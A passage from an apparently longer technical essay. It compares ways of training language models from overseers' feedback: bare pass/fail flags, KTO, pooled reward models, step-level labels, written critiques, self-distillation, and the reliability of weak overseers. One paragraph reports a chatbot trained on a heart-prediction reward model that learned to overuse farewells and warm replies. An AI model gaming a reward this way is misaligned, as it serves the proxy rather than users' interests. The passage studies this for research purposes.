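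A change of prompt can decide whether a model learns anything. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes a model with about a billion weights that solved only 0.08% of school mathematics problems when its prompt contained only instructions. At that rate, 99.4% of groups of eight attempts contained only failures and so could not produce an update. The model often produced the markers that should surround an answer but put no answer between them. With three worked examples in the prompt, and the same weights and overseer's standard, its success rate rose to 18.3%, and about 80% of groups could produce an update.

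An average success rate can hide how many problems produce no update. Bay and Yearick used records of Llama-3.1-8B attempting 215,608 mathematics problems 64 times each. They calculate that 44% of the problems would produce no update with groups of eight attempts, and 17% would produce none even with groups of 64. The model never solved 4.0% of the problems and always solved 7.2%, and they treat these as impossible to learn from at any group size. That is probably too pessimistic, because a model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average has a 53% chance of failing 64 times in a row.

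The share of groups that produce no update also changes during training. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes a run in which this share reached 85% at the worst point, leaving the model effectively frozen. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) finds a strong negative correlation (−0.86) between the share of problems with no correct attempt and a model's performance. This doesn't prove that the missing updates cause poor performance, since a weaker model will also fail every attempt on more problems.

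The simplest remedy is to discard the useless groups. In *DAPO* (2025), software kept sampling problems until it had a full batch of groups with both correct and incorrect attempts. This change, the last of several to the training, raised a 32-billion-weight model's score on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics test, from 42 to 50. But *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that discarding groups neglects the hardest problems, which rarely produce a mixed group. Its method allows more attempts at harder problems. This helps when success is rare, but *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) notes that no way of choosing problems can produce an update on one that the model never solves.

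Developers can also compare rewards with a baseline other than the group's own average. Song and colleagues had to choose a baseline when training on answers that a model had revised after reading critiques. If two of eight first answers pass and all eight revisions do, subtracting the revisions' average gives every revision an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from them. Subtracting the first answers' average instead gives each revision an advantage of +0.75. If all eight reports fail, a fixed baseline would also produce an update, but it would only make those eight reports less likely, without favouring a better one.

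A bare flag can therefore be enough in training only if the model already succeeds some of the time. *DeepSeekMath* offers some evidence that training mostly makes those successes more frequent. When its model answered a question several times, training raised the chance that the most common answer was right, but not the chance that at least one answer was.

### Learning from one report at a time

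GRPO needs several attempts at the same task, but an overseer checking everyday work may see only one report on each drug.

Older methods need at least a pair of answers. Developers who train a reward model on preference labels usually assume that the probability of an annotator preferring answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two answers. A one-point lead means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead means 88%. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and uses the pairs to adjust the language model directly. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both changes from the starting model.

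A flag on a single report has no second answer to compare it with. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, devised a method that needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each answer. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists whose theory describes how people judge gains and losses from a reference point. For an answer labelled "good", training tries to increase

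1 / (1 + e^−β(r − z))

where r is the logarithm of how many times more likely the answer has become since the start of training. The reference point z is an estimate of how far the model's answers in general have drifted from the starting model, and β controls how quickly the curve levels off. For a "bad" answer, r and z change places. A model that tries to make good answers more likely by drifting in every direction raises z as well as r, and so gains little.

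The curve is steepest when r equals z. Once β(r − z) reaches 4 or −4, the push on the weights is about 14 times weaker than at that point. Under KTO, a "good" answer therefore has little effect on the weights if the model has come to assign it a very low probability. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that this protects the model from mislabelled answers but may stop it learning from difficult ones.

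KTO did at least as well as DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion weights. In one comparison on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, a model scored 40.0% after DPO and 53.5% after KTO on the same data. It still scored 50.0% when KTO used only one answer from each pair. KTO's gains over DPO on tests of general knowledge and programming were under a point. With a different model, KTO still beat DPO with 90% of the good answers discarded. This is encouraging for overseers who mostly flag faults.

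However, these experiments tested bare labels under favourable conditions. The researchers made most of the labels by calling the preferred answer in each pair "good" and the other "bad". The good answers also didn't have to come from the model in training, so KTO can teach a model to write answers it would never have produced on its own. In that case, much of the information comes from the text of the good answer rather than its label.

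### Pooling flags in a reward model

One "unsupported" flag on sentence 17 could refer to any of several faults, but flags on many other reports can help narrow them down. Suppose the overseer also flags comparisons between men and women when the trial has no separate results for each sex, but passes them when it does. Then the overseer probably flagged sentence 17 because the trial lacks those results, not because of the word "better". A reward model trained on enough flags can learn this pattern and apply it to a drug that no overseer has reviewed.

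How many flags a reward model needs depends on how consistently the overseer gives them. If an overseer flags 30% of reports with a certain feature and 20% of those without it, a statistician would need roughly 300 reports of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The reward model also has to find the feature among many others in the same reports.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pooled labels from Meta's chatbot, where users put a heart on only about 0.1% of replies. The researchers collected a million examples, including 100,000 with hearts, and trained a version of Llama with 8 billion weights to predict which replies would get one. Its average scores for ten versions of the chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with how often users gave each version a heart. When the researchers used the predictions as a reward, hearts became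 up to 28% more common in a live test.

The reward model had learned a real pattern in users' reactions, but it was mostly a preference for warm, encouraging replies. The model was poor at telling true replies from false ones, and it scored farewells highly, so the chatbot trained with it overused them. An overseer's "unsupported" flags should carry more information about evidence than users' reactions do, but a reward model could still learn a shortcut, such as lowering the score of any report that mentions older patients.

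Pooling also raises the question of what a missing label means. Han and colleagues treated a reply without a heart as a negative example, although most users who like a reply probably don't press anything. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem and another, that some replies are more likely than others to get any reaction, and introduces a training method to correct for both. An overseer who checks only the cardiology reports creates similar problems, because unflagged reports on other drugs may contain just as many unsupported claims.

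A reward model can also produce an update when the overseer's own labels would not. If the overseer would flag all eight reports, a reward model might still score them from 0.10 to 0.18, and GRPO will favour the higher-scoring ones. This helps if those reports are closer to being acceptable. But GRPO's scaling makes small differences count as much as large ones, so if the scores differ only because of errors in the reward model, those errors affect training as much as real differences in quality would.

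### Many ways to pass

A yes/no reward is the same for every answer that passes. The model could avoid its unsupported comparison by finding a better trial, stating that the trial did not report results by age, or leaving age out. A model that always leaves age out gets the same reward as one that uses all three solutions.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that any mixture of passing answers gets the maximum reward, so the reward alone gives no reason to prefer one mixture to another. Developers often add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The algorithm then tries to maximise

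average reward − β × drift

where drift measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from their starting values, and β (a different setting from KTO's) controls the strength of the penalty.

In Dymetman's example, a model initially gives three passing answers probabilities of 10%, 22% and 18%, and failing answers the remaining 50%. If the reward eliminates the failures and the penalty is very weak, the ideal probabilities are 20%, 44% and 36%. Each passing answer doubles in probability, so their proportions stay the same. For the drug report, the model would stop making unsupported comparisons but would still find better trials, admit the gap or leave age out in the same proportions as before.

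The best result for a given β multiplies the odds of passing by e^(1/β). At β = 0.23, the odds rise about 77-fold, raising a model's pass rate from 10% to about 90%, or from 50% to about 99%. Developers who use the same β for two models may therefore be asking for quite different levels of reliability.

These calculations assume that the model can produce any set of probabilities. Dymetman also tests a model that can't. It writes three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and passes if the first matches the last, but its choice of each symbol depends only on the one before. Nine sequences pass. At β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222, because this model can easily pass by repeating the previous symbol. At β = 0.1, 97% went to 000 alone. Lowering β weakened the penalty, which made the model pass more often but left its output with almost no variety.

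Language models can use far more context, and Dymetman presents this kind of collapse as a likely tendency, not a certainty. It fits a pattern Dymetman cites from other studies, in which models trained on yes/no rewards often do better on a single attempt but become less likely to succeed at least once in many attempts, and sometimes do worse on that measure than the starting model. A model with little variety also produces more groups in which every attempt gets the same label, so it learns less from later flags. Some developers drop the penalty anyway. *DAPO* does so because models that learn long reasoning have to move far from where they started.

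### Putting the label in the right place

If an overseer flags sentence 17, the algorithm can penalize that sentence alone. Wu and colleagues' reward models, described earlier, used this kind of information to score each sentence separately.

How much a localised flag helps depends on how the algorithm uses it. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO in which a reward model scores every step of a solution, and each token's advantage is the sum of the scaled scores for its own step and all later ones. If sentence 17 of a 40-sentence report gets a scaled score of −1 and the rest get 0, every token in the first 17 sentences has an advantage of −1, and every token in the last 23 has 0. This is reasonable in a proof, where an early step may have caused the later mistake, but in a report it also penalises a sentence that only gives the drug's name. For reports, developers may do better to confine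 the penalty to the flagged sentence.

Even with this rule, step scores gave better results than whole-answer scores on both tests in *DeepSeekMath*'s comparison. *GRPO-VPS* (2026) also reports higher average accuracy and shorter answers than GRPO after adding step-level supervision. The method evaluates steps using changes in the model's beliefs as it reasons, so nobody has to label them by hand.

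Step labels from people can be unreliable too. PRM800K, published by Lightman and colleagues in 2023, is a large set of reasoning steps that trained annotators labelled carefully. *DeepSeekMath* estimates that about 20% of its labels are still wrong. If sound and faulty steps were mislabelled at the same rate, the average difference between their labels would shrink to 60% of what it would be without errors. The labels would still point in the right direction on average, but the model would need more of them.

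An algorithm can sometimes locate a fault without a label that says where it is. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) shows the model a correct attempt from the same group and recalculates the probability of each token in a failed one. If the probability of "better" in sentence 17 falls from 60% to 15%, that token gets an advantage of log(0.15/0.60), or −1.39. Tokens whose probability hasn't changed get zero.

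On science questions and tasks that required software tools, this method averaged 70.2% accuracy, compared with 66.6% for an improved version of GRPO. It scored higher in seven of ten combinations of model and subject. About two-thirds of the average gain came from one combination, the Olmo model on chemistry, where accuracy was 80.0% instead of 56.7%, so the usual benefit may be modest. The method also needs at least one correct attempt to compare with the failures, so in this form it can't help with a task the model always fails.

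### Several yes/no questions

An overseer can also replace the single verdict with a checklist, like the six-statement grid that Louw and van Rooy gave their students. Suppose a report has six requirements and the model meets each one 60% of the time, independently of the others. It meets all six in only 4.7% of attempts, so with a single pass/fail label, 68% of groups of eight attempts would produce no update. If the reward is instead the number of requirements met, a group produces no update only when all eight reports have the same total, which happens about once in 8,000 groups.

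A checklist makes it easier to compare attempts, but it doesn't show which sentence is at fault. GRPO applies a single total, such as five out of six, to the whole report. Two reports with different faults can get the same total and therefore the same advantage. To penalize particular passages, the overseer would have to attach the checklist answers to them.

Developers also have to decide how much each question counts. Han and colleagues faced a similar choice when they combined their heart predictions with rewards for helpfulness and safety. They kept the helpfulness weight at 0.7 and the safety weight at 0.3. The helpfulness score fell by 4% when they gave hearts a weight of 0.1, and by 16% at 0.3. In a checklist for medical reports, giving more weight to an easy question about layout could similarly lower the score on a hard one about evidence.

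A model can't learn a requirement from partial credit if it never meets that requirement. If all eight reports in a group compare age groups without evidence, they all lose the same point, and subtracting the group average cancels the deduction. The model may keep improving its layout and citations while the unsupported comparison has no effect on its weights.

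## Bare labels and written critiques compared in training

When all eight reports in a group make the same unsupported comparison, a written critique can still help. If the overseer explains that the trial gives one average for all ages, the model may write a sound revision, which gives the training algorithm a good report to learn from. Song and colleagues tested two ways of using critiques to improve a model's first answers, which it writes before seeing any critique.

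### Learning the revision or learning the critique

One way is to train the model to write its revised answer from the question alone. This is a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own better answers. Song and colleagues tell the model to write each revision as a fresh solution, because a first answer that refers to earlier criticism would make no sense.

Removing the critique creates a statistical problem, because the model might almost never write that revision without it. An exact correction would weight each revision by how much less likely it is without the critique. If every token is 1% less likely, a 500-token revision gets a weight of 0.7%, and a few revisions with unusually large weights can dominate training. Song and colleagues dropped the correction, which biased the updates but made training more stable and gave better results. Imitating only the correct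 revisions worked less well, since the model then learned nothing from the failed ones.

The other way is to train the model to predict what the critic wrote, given a question and the model's own attempt, alongside ordinary training on rewards. For the drug report, it would learn to write "The trial gives one average for all ages" after reading sentence 17. This method doesn't directly teach the model to write a better sentence 17, but the same weights produce both the critiques and the reports, so learning to spot the fault may help the model avoid it.

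Song and colleagues partially explain why predicting critiques helps. With rewards alone, the number of attempts needed to tell whether a small weight change would help is proportional to 1/p, where p is the share of attempts that succeed. At a success rate of 5.8%, 1/p is about 17, and at 0.1% it is 1,000. Critiques let the model learn from failed attempts in the meantime. The argument assumes a simplified model early in training, and it shows that the weights move in directions that rewards barely affect, but not that the answers improve.

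Both methods beat training on rewards alone. The learner was Llama-3.1-8B, and these are the scores of its first answers.

| Test | Before training | Rewards only | Learning the revision | Learning the critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-teller puzzles (Knights and Knaves) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest path through a grid | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500, after training on the DAPO problems | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
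| MATH500, after training on DeepMath | 37.6% | 55.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| LitBench stories, out of 10 | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench, out of 10 | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The gains were largest where the test closely resembled the training. The same generator produced the puzzles for training and testing, whereas MATH500 is a separate set of 500 competition problems. Training on the DAPO problems raised the MATH500 score by 4.1 points, or about 20 more correct answers. The same story-trained models were evaluated on both writing tests, and they gained less on WritingBench, which includes other kinds of writing.

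Song and colleagues also tried Feedback Descent, which uses critiques to improve text without changing the model's weights. It scored 8.25 on the stories, well above training on rewards, but only 5.5% on the truth-teller puzzles. Apparently the model could already write stories that the AI judge rated highly, with some guidance, but couldn't yet solve the puzzles.

### Replacing the critique with "incorrect"

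Any second attempt gives a model another chance to succeed, so these gains alone don't show that the wording of the critiques mattered. To test this, Song and colleagues replaced each critique with "Your previous answer was incorrect" (or "correct") and left the rest of the self-distillation method unchanged. The model did worse on the truth-teller puzzles and MATH500, in its first answers and in its revisions. They plot the results as training curves and don't give final scores, so it's hard to say how much worse the model did.

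This is probably because self-distillation depends on the revisions being better than the first answers. Suppose a model solves a puzzle 6% of the time on its first try and 50% of the time after a critique. Half of the revisions are then correct and can serve as examples. If the bare label "incorrect" raises the success rate only to 8%, the revisions are hardly better than new answers written without feedback.

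The critique made little difference in one case, the first answers on truth-teller puzzles after ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts. This method trains the model by rewarding revisions it writes with the critique in view. The model can therefore learn to use critiques well without changing how it answers before it sees one. As with Truscott and Hsu's students, the improvement in revising didn't carry over to new work.

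Song and colleagues ran this comparison on puzzles and mathematics, where "incorrect" has a definite meaning, but not on stories. They also didn't train a model to predict bare labels, so there is no bare-label result to compare with the 88.0% on truth-teller puzzles.

### What the larger model gave away

The critic in these experiments was a version of Qwen3 with 235 billion weights, nearly 30 times as many as the learner. Its explanations may have taught the learner things that a critic of the learner's own size could not have.

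Some of its critiques contained the answer. In one grid puzzle, the learner wrongly declared the destination unreachable. The critique listed every cell on a working route, and the learner's revision followed it. In a mathematics problem, the learner used the right method but made an addition error, and the critique gave the correct total, 56,841. On the scale at the start, these critiques also count as supplied corrections.

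A critique of the learner's answer to a truth-teller puzzle revealed much less. It objected that the learner had assumed without proof that a character called Avery was truthful, and suggested testing each assumption for contradictions. The learner then identified all five characters correctly, but Avery was truthful, as it had assumed, and it never wrote out the deduction. The hint may have helped, or the second try may have been lucky.

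Training a model to predict critiques raises the same problem more directly, because after each attempt the learner imitates a critique of up to 200 words written by a much stronger model. Imitating any text by that model, such as a worked solution to a different problem, could produce some of the same improvement. The Critique-GRPO experiments described earlier have a similar weakness, since GPT-4o wrote the critiques for much smaller models.

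A fair test would hold the critic's knowledge constant and change only the feedback it gives. The same critic could write a full critique for one learner, mark the faulty line for another, and give a third only its verdict. Several studies come close to this design, or use a critic no stronger than the learner.

### Rereading an attempt with the feedback in view

Hübotter and colleagues' method shows a model either a correct attempt from the same group or written feedback, then recalculates the probability of every token in the model's original attempt, without using a separate critic.

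In one example, a model has to write a function that returns "all numbers from 1 to n", and it includes n. The feedback is "Don't include n." When the model rereads its code with this comment in view, the tokens that extend the range to n become less likely, alternatives that would stop it earlier become more likely, and most other tokens hardly change in probability. Training then moves the model towards these new probabilities. The model has to work out from the comment which tokens to change.

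The main test used 131 programming contest problems from LiveCodeBench. The feedback came from running the code and could include, for example, a division by zero on line 73 and the input that caused it. An 8-billion-parameter model reached 48.8% with this method and 41.2% with an improved version of GRPO, which used only scores. The method matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the attempts.

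As described earlier, the method beat GRPO by 3.6 points on science and tool use. It did so without written feedback, using only bare labels to identify a successful attempt for comparison. Bare labels can therefore provide part of the benefit of a critique, as long as at least one attempt succeeds.

Another experiment on the programming problems shows what the written feedback added. Hübotter and colleagues changed what the model saw as it reread each attempt and trained it for 60 steps.

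| What the model saw | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Output from running the code | 39.9% |
| One of its own successful attempts | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, with the original attempt also in the prompt | 44.5% |

Adding written feedback to the model's own successes raised its score by 5.7 points, with no stronger model involved. Written feedback alone was less useful than those successes alone. In the standard prompt, the model sees the error output only if no attempt at the problem has succeeded. If the combined version worked the same way, the written feedback helped on exactly the problems where bare labels produce no update.

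Including the original attempt made the results worse. Before training, a model that saw the attempt produced a program with the same test output 30.0% of the time, compared with 10.1% when it didn't see the attempt. Similarly, in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, showing small programming models their failed program made the next one worse.

Some of the benefit came from the content of the feedback and some from giving each token its own signal. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged the signals for all the tokens in an attempt into one number, the method still beat GRPO, but by less than with separate signals. A model also has to be good enough to use the feedback. The method did only slightly better than GRPO on a model with 0.6 billion weights, and worse than GRPO on an older model with 1.5 billion.

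The programming result may be weak evidence of how a model would do on new problems. Hübotter and colleagues apparently used the same problems for training and validation, and the training tests were a random half of the validation tests. A model could therefore improve by learning those 131 problems. This is less of a concern for the science and tool-use results because they come from separate questions.

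### The same critic giving a comment or a score

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, used the same critic for both kinds of feedback. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, commented on each answer and scored it. One learner trained on the comments and another on the scores.

To train the model that used comments, the researchers put each comment before the question, as a description of the answer to come. Given "Incoherent and incomplete" and a question, the model learned to write the answer that had received that comment. After training, the researchers asked for good answers by putting a favourable comment in the prompt. They then repeated the training on new answers with new comments.

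Comments and scores worked about equally well. On five mathematics tests, the learner trained on comments averaged 38.7% and the one trained on scores averaged 38.4%. On three tests of general reasoning, training on comments gave 47.8% and the best method that used scores gave 47.5%. The learner had learned to distinguish favourable comments from damning ones, since it scored 68.5% on MATH500 after a favourable comment and 17.1% after a damning one. The mathematics average was 2.5 points lower with casual comments like a user's than with comments like a professional reviewer's.

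This is evidence against the idea that a model always learns more from written comments than from scores. However, the comments were general verdicts, such as "Correct and clear, though slightly verbose", and the learner never used one to fix an answer. They added little to a score except a few remarks about style, so they contained little that could have helped more than a score did.

Luo and colleagues also trained a model only to write the comments, and its average mathematics score fell from 27.0% to 9.1%. Song and colleagues got good results from training a model to predict critiques, but the critiques were detailed and the model was also learning from rewards. Learning to call an answer "unfocused" probably doesn't help a model much with finding a better one.

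### Critics no larger than the learner

In STRIDE, the training method by Zhang and colleagues, the critic is about the same size as the learner, and both improve during training. The critic comments on each step of a solution and then judges whether the final answer is right. Its reward depends only on that verdict, so nobody has to label the steps. When the learner fails a problem and the critic recognises the failure, the software cuts the solution at the first step the critic faulted, and the learner reads the critique and continues from there.

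Zhang and colleagues also tried restarting without the critique. In this version, the location of the fault affects where the learner restarts, but the learner reads no explanation, so this is close to a test of a localised flag.

| Where the learner restarted | Critique in view | MATH500 score |
|---|---|---|
| No restarts, rewards only | No | 74.6% |
| At the first faulted step | No | 74.8% |
| At the first faulted step | Yes | 78.5% |
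| At that step and every earlier one | No | 79.1% |
| At that step and every earlier one | Yes | 84.6% |

The location alone added almost nothing, while the critique added 3.7 points with one restart and 5.5 with several. Restarting from more places also helped, even without any text. One reason may be that the flags were often wrong. GPT-5 judged that the critic located errors correctly only 8% of the time at the start of training and 68% at the end. If the mistake is in step 3 and the critic flags step 5, a learner that restarts only at step 5 keeps the mistake, but one that also restarts at every earlier step has a chance to remove it. An accurate localised flag might therefore have done much better than 74.8%.

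A competing method, TANGO, trains a similar critic but converts its comments into a score for each step. With Qwen models, STRIDE averaged 51.1% across five mathematics tests and TANGO averaged 46.1%. With Llama, the averages were 36.0% and 33.5%. The critics were about equally good at judging answers, so the difference probably comes from how the two methods used the comments. The Qwen comparison is slightly less reliable because TANGO's figures come from an earlier paper.

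The critic didn't have to be larger than the learner, but it did have to write good critiques. With a critic that had received no such training, the learner reached only 75.2% on MATH500, barely above its score with rewards alone. The training used only right-or-wrong verdicts, so the critic in effect learned from bare labels to write explanations that helped the learner.

Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, go further and use a single model as both learner and critic. The model takes an action, such as asking a customer for an order number, and predicts in words how the conversation will go. Training makes these predictions agree with what happens next. The model then uses them to criticise the action, writes a better one and learns to take the better action on its first try.

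They compared this with GRPO on hard mathematics problems, the guessing game 20 Questions, and simulated customer service, where the model had to talk to customers and change their orders or flight bookings.

| Model and training | Hard mathematics | 20 Questions | Retail service | Airline service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights, GRPO | 52.5% | 18.4% | 32% | 11% |
| 7 billion weights, own critiques | 56.2% | 26.0% | 42% | 22% |
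| 32 billion weights, GRPO | 71.8% | 25.6% | 49% | 39% |
| 32 billion weights, own critiques | 72.7% | 32.1% | 56% | 43% |

The models trained only on retail conversations, so the airline results show that some of what they learned carried over to a new setting. On mathematics, the larger model did slightly better (73.4%) with PPO, an older algorithm that also learns from scores. Hong and colleagues treat a whole solution as one action, so for mathematics their critic could only learn to predict whether the answer would be right, but in a long conversation it could learn which question or order change led to failure.

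The written critic predicted success less accurately than a critic trained to predict a number. When the researchers converted its critiques into predicted chances of success, they explained 33% of the variation in retail results, compared with 41% for the numerical critic. The critiques were useful because the model could act on them. A numerical score can help the model choose among actions it has already written, but it doesn't suggest what else to try. The model completed 29% of the retail tasks when it used the critiques only to choose among existing actions, and 42% when it used them to write a new one.

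A critic's knowledge can also come from people. In *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used hand-written rules to describe movements in simulated robot, driving and navigation tasks. The rules measured things like the distance to an object, then picked one phrase about progress, one about the quality of the movement and one about how to correct it. These labels resemble coded flags with a suggested fix. The method beat others that relied on numerical signals, but it needed someone who knew each task well enough to write its rules.

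### When self-distillation fails

Several papers from the second half of 2026 cast more doubt on methods in which a model rereads its own attempts with extra information. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) tested the method of Hübotter and colleagues and a similar one on programming, science, tool use and mathematics. The gains did not consistently extend to unseen problems. The paper attributes most of them to overfitting or to transferring ways of reasoning the model already had, and little to the extra information. The 48.8% on programming problems is therefore weaker evidence that feedback teaches a general skill.

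Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, studied models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights on mathematics and programming. Self-distillation helped only under narrow conditions. Otherwise the models wrote needlessly longer answers, got steadily worse or collapsed. The signal for each token depended on both the meaning of the text in the model's prompt and how well the model's style of reasoning matched that text. This signal didn't predict whether training would succeed.

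A model that has been shown the answer may also undervalue the search for it. In one of Hübotter and colleagues' examples, a GRPO-trained model wrote 5,549 tokens on a chemistry question, including 25 uses of "Wait", and got it wrong. Their own model answered correctly in 764 tokens. They present this as more efficient reasoning, which it was for that question. But *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) found that in models that reason at length, the same kind of feedback can damage the search that helps them solve hard problems. Stopping to consider another approach looks like a mistake to a model that has been shown which one works, even though a model without that information may need to stop.

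Finding the fault may take explicit reasoning, as it did in earlier studies that *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) cites. A critic that works through the solution first can write out this reasoning, but a model that only rereads the solution and recalculates probabilities cannot.

*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) proves that self-distillation can make a model worse even when the feedback improves its answers. The following example has the same structure as the proof. Suppose an excellent report earns 1, a mediocre one 0.5 and a bad one 0.

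| | Excellent | Mediocre | Bad | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without feedback | 10.0% | 60.0% | 30.0% | 0.400 |
| Same model with feedback in view | 50.0% | 2.0% | 48.0% | 0.510 |
| Model without feedback, after a small update | 13.7% | 49.7% | 36.6% | 0.385 |

When the model sees the feedback, it almost never writes a mediocre report, so the update mainly lowers the probability of mediocre reports. Most of that probability goes to bad reports, which were already more common than excellent ones. If the update instead moved each probability a tenth of the way towards its value with feedback, the average would rise to 0.411.

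Agrawal and colleagues built a method called DistIL around this second kind of update. It also gives early tokens credit for disagreements that appear later in the answer. On the LiveCodeBench problems, it passed every test in 48.2% of attempts, compared with 46.7% for Hübotter and colleagues' method and 40.5% for GRPO. Hübotter and colleagues' method also beat GRPO in the original study, but the new result doesn't settle the doubts about unseen problems. In longer runs on science questions, their method was less stable, and on biology its chance of getting at least one correct answer in 16 attempts fell sharply after about 100 steps.

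### Problems that every attempt fails

Text has its clearest advantage on problems where bare labels produce no update. Agrawal and colleagues collected 738 mathematics problems, each of which a 4-billion-weight model had failed 512 times. Training with GRPO did not change the test scores of that model or an 8-billion-weight model at all. DistIL, which showed the models a correct solution as they reread their attempts, raised scores on most of the tests.

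When the models simply learned to copy the solutions, they did worse on most tests than before training. The experiment shows that extra information can get a model past the deadlock, but not that an overseer's comments would be enough, because a correct solution contains far more information than an ordinary critique.

Hübotter and colleagues gave a model very hard programming problems and updated it after each failed attempt, using only the output from running its code. The model found solutions in about a third as many attempts as independent sampling needed. A right-or-wrong reward couldn't have helped before the first success.

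STRIDE's results suggest that a critic the same size as the learner can help on problems where every first attempt has failed. On these problems, 6.8% of restarts succeeded with critiques in view, compared with 3.8% of restarts from the same places without them. If every problem had these success rates, 43% of groups of eight restarts would contain at least one success with critiques, and 27% without. Most restarts still failed with critiques, but there was more often a success for the reward to reinforce.

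## What a weaker overseer can judge reliably

In most of these experiments, the critic had the right answer, output from running the code, or many more parameters than the learner. An overseer who knows less than the model has none of these, and may notice that something is wrong without being able to say what.

Suppose the drug report includes the model's own reanalysis of a trial, which concludes that the drug prevents more strokes in patients over 65. A doctor can't see how the conclusion follows and marks it "unclear". The mark is true even if the analysis is sound, because it means only that the doctor couldn't follow it. A critique would require the doctor to say what was wrong. The doctor might write "You didn't allow for the higher doses that older patients took" when the model did allow for them. The model would then have to disregard its overseer or spoil a correct analysis.

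An overseer can more easily be wrong when it marks a passage "unsupported" or "incorrect" than when it marks it "unclear", because the first two are claims about the text rather than the reader. They are still more reliable than a critique, which must also identify the cause of the fault. If an overseer's flags are right 80% of the time, and it picks the right cause for 60% of the real faults, only 48% of its critiques will be right.

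Expert reviewers also agree more about where a problem is than about what it is. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. When one reviewer made a criticism, a second reviewer criticised the same part of the paper 43.8% of the time and made the same criticism 25.8% of the time. Two different criticisms of one passage can both be right, so the gap isn't all error, but some of the criticisms were wrong. Scientists from the same subfields judged 92.3% of the criticisms by each paper's best reviewer correct, and 79.1% of those by its worst. These reviewers were specialists who chose what to criticise, so an overseer who knows less than the writer would probably do worse.

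### When the text should stay difficult

Even an accurate report of confusion can be a bad reason to change the text. The doctor may have been confused because they never learned about survival curves, a standard way to handle patients who leave a trial early, which the reanalysis used. If every report with survival curves gets flagged, training will make the model use them less often. It may switch to simple averages, which the doctor can follow but which mishandle the patients who left.

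Readers' backgrounds affect what they find difficult. In *Predicting Lexical Complexity in English Texts* (2021), 14 annotators rated the word "granules" in a biomedical text as easy and four rated it as difficult, probably because some already knew the word. In *JUDGEBERT* (2025), five people rated how simple legal sentences were, and two regularly disagreed with the other three, possibly because their expertise differed. In such cases, the raters may all be right. For a leaflet that patients will read, the four people who found "granules" difficult are a better guide than the other 14.

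Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested what happens when a grader consistently rejects something that is fine. They trained small models to add and subtract decimals, with a grader that rejected correct answers containing a common formatting symbol. The models first stopped using the symbol and then learned the arithmetic, ending up about as accurate as models trained with a faultless grader. They didn't need the symbol because they could lay out the same sum another way. But a model that gives up survival curves can't answer the doctor's question if only those curves can answer it.

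Weak judges may also make most of their wrong rejections on difficult work. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes an automatic judge that had no answer key. It rejected 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. The share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them got stronger. Training on such a judge's labels would discourage correct answers mainly on the hardest problems.

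### How often overseers agree on a flag

In Rashkin and colleagues' check, raters agreed more often about support than about clarity. But when a label is rare, raters can agree on a high percentage of items and still often disagree about which ones should get that label.

In Kim and colleagues' study, two scientists independently rated each of 908 criticisms. They agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a criticism was correct and, where both went on to judge its evidence, 88.0% of the time on whether the evidence was sufficient. But they rated nearly all the criticisms correct and nearly all the evidence sufficient, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.28 for correctness and 0.12 for evidence.

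If both scientists used the unfavourable labels equally often, these figures imply that when one called the evidence insufficient, the other agreed only about 19% of the time, compared with about 36% for "incorrect". Kim and colleagues prefer a different measure, Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to lopsided labels and gives 0.82 for correctness and 0.86 for evidence. The scientists agreed well on what should pass but much less on what to flag, which is the judgment a model learns from when it is trained on flags.

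Detailed instructions seem to help annotators agree on how difficult a sentence is. Annotators who followed the rules in *Guidelines for Fine-grained Sentence-level Arabic Readability Annotation* (2024) sorted sentences by difficulty with an average kappa of 0.77. This version of kappa gives partial credit for near misses, so it isn't directly comparable with the scientists' figures, but the result suggests that difficulty isn't entirely subjective.

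### What wrong labels cost

Suppose half of all reports deserve a flag and the overseer's label is wrong with probability e, equally often in both directions. The label then carries

1 − H(e)

bits, where H is the entropy formula from earlier. If several overseers make independent errors, they can recover much of the loss by voting.

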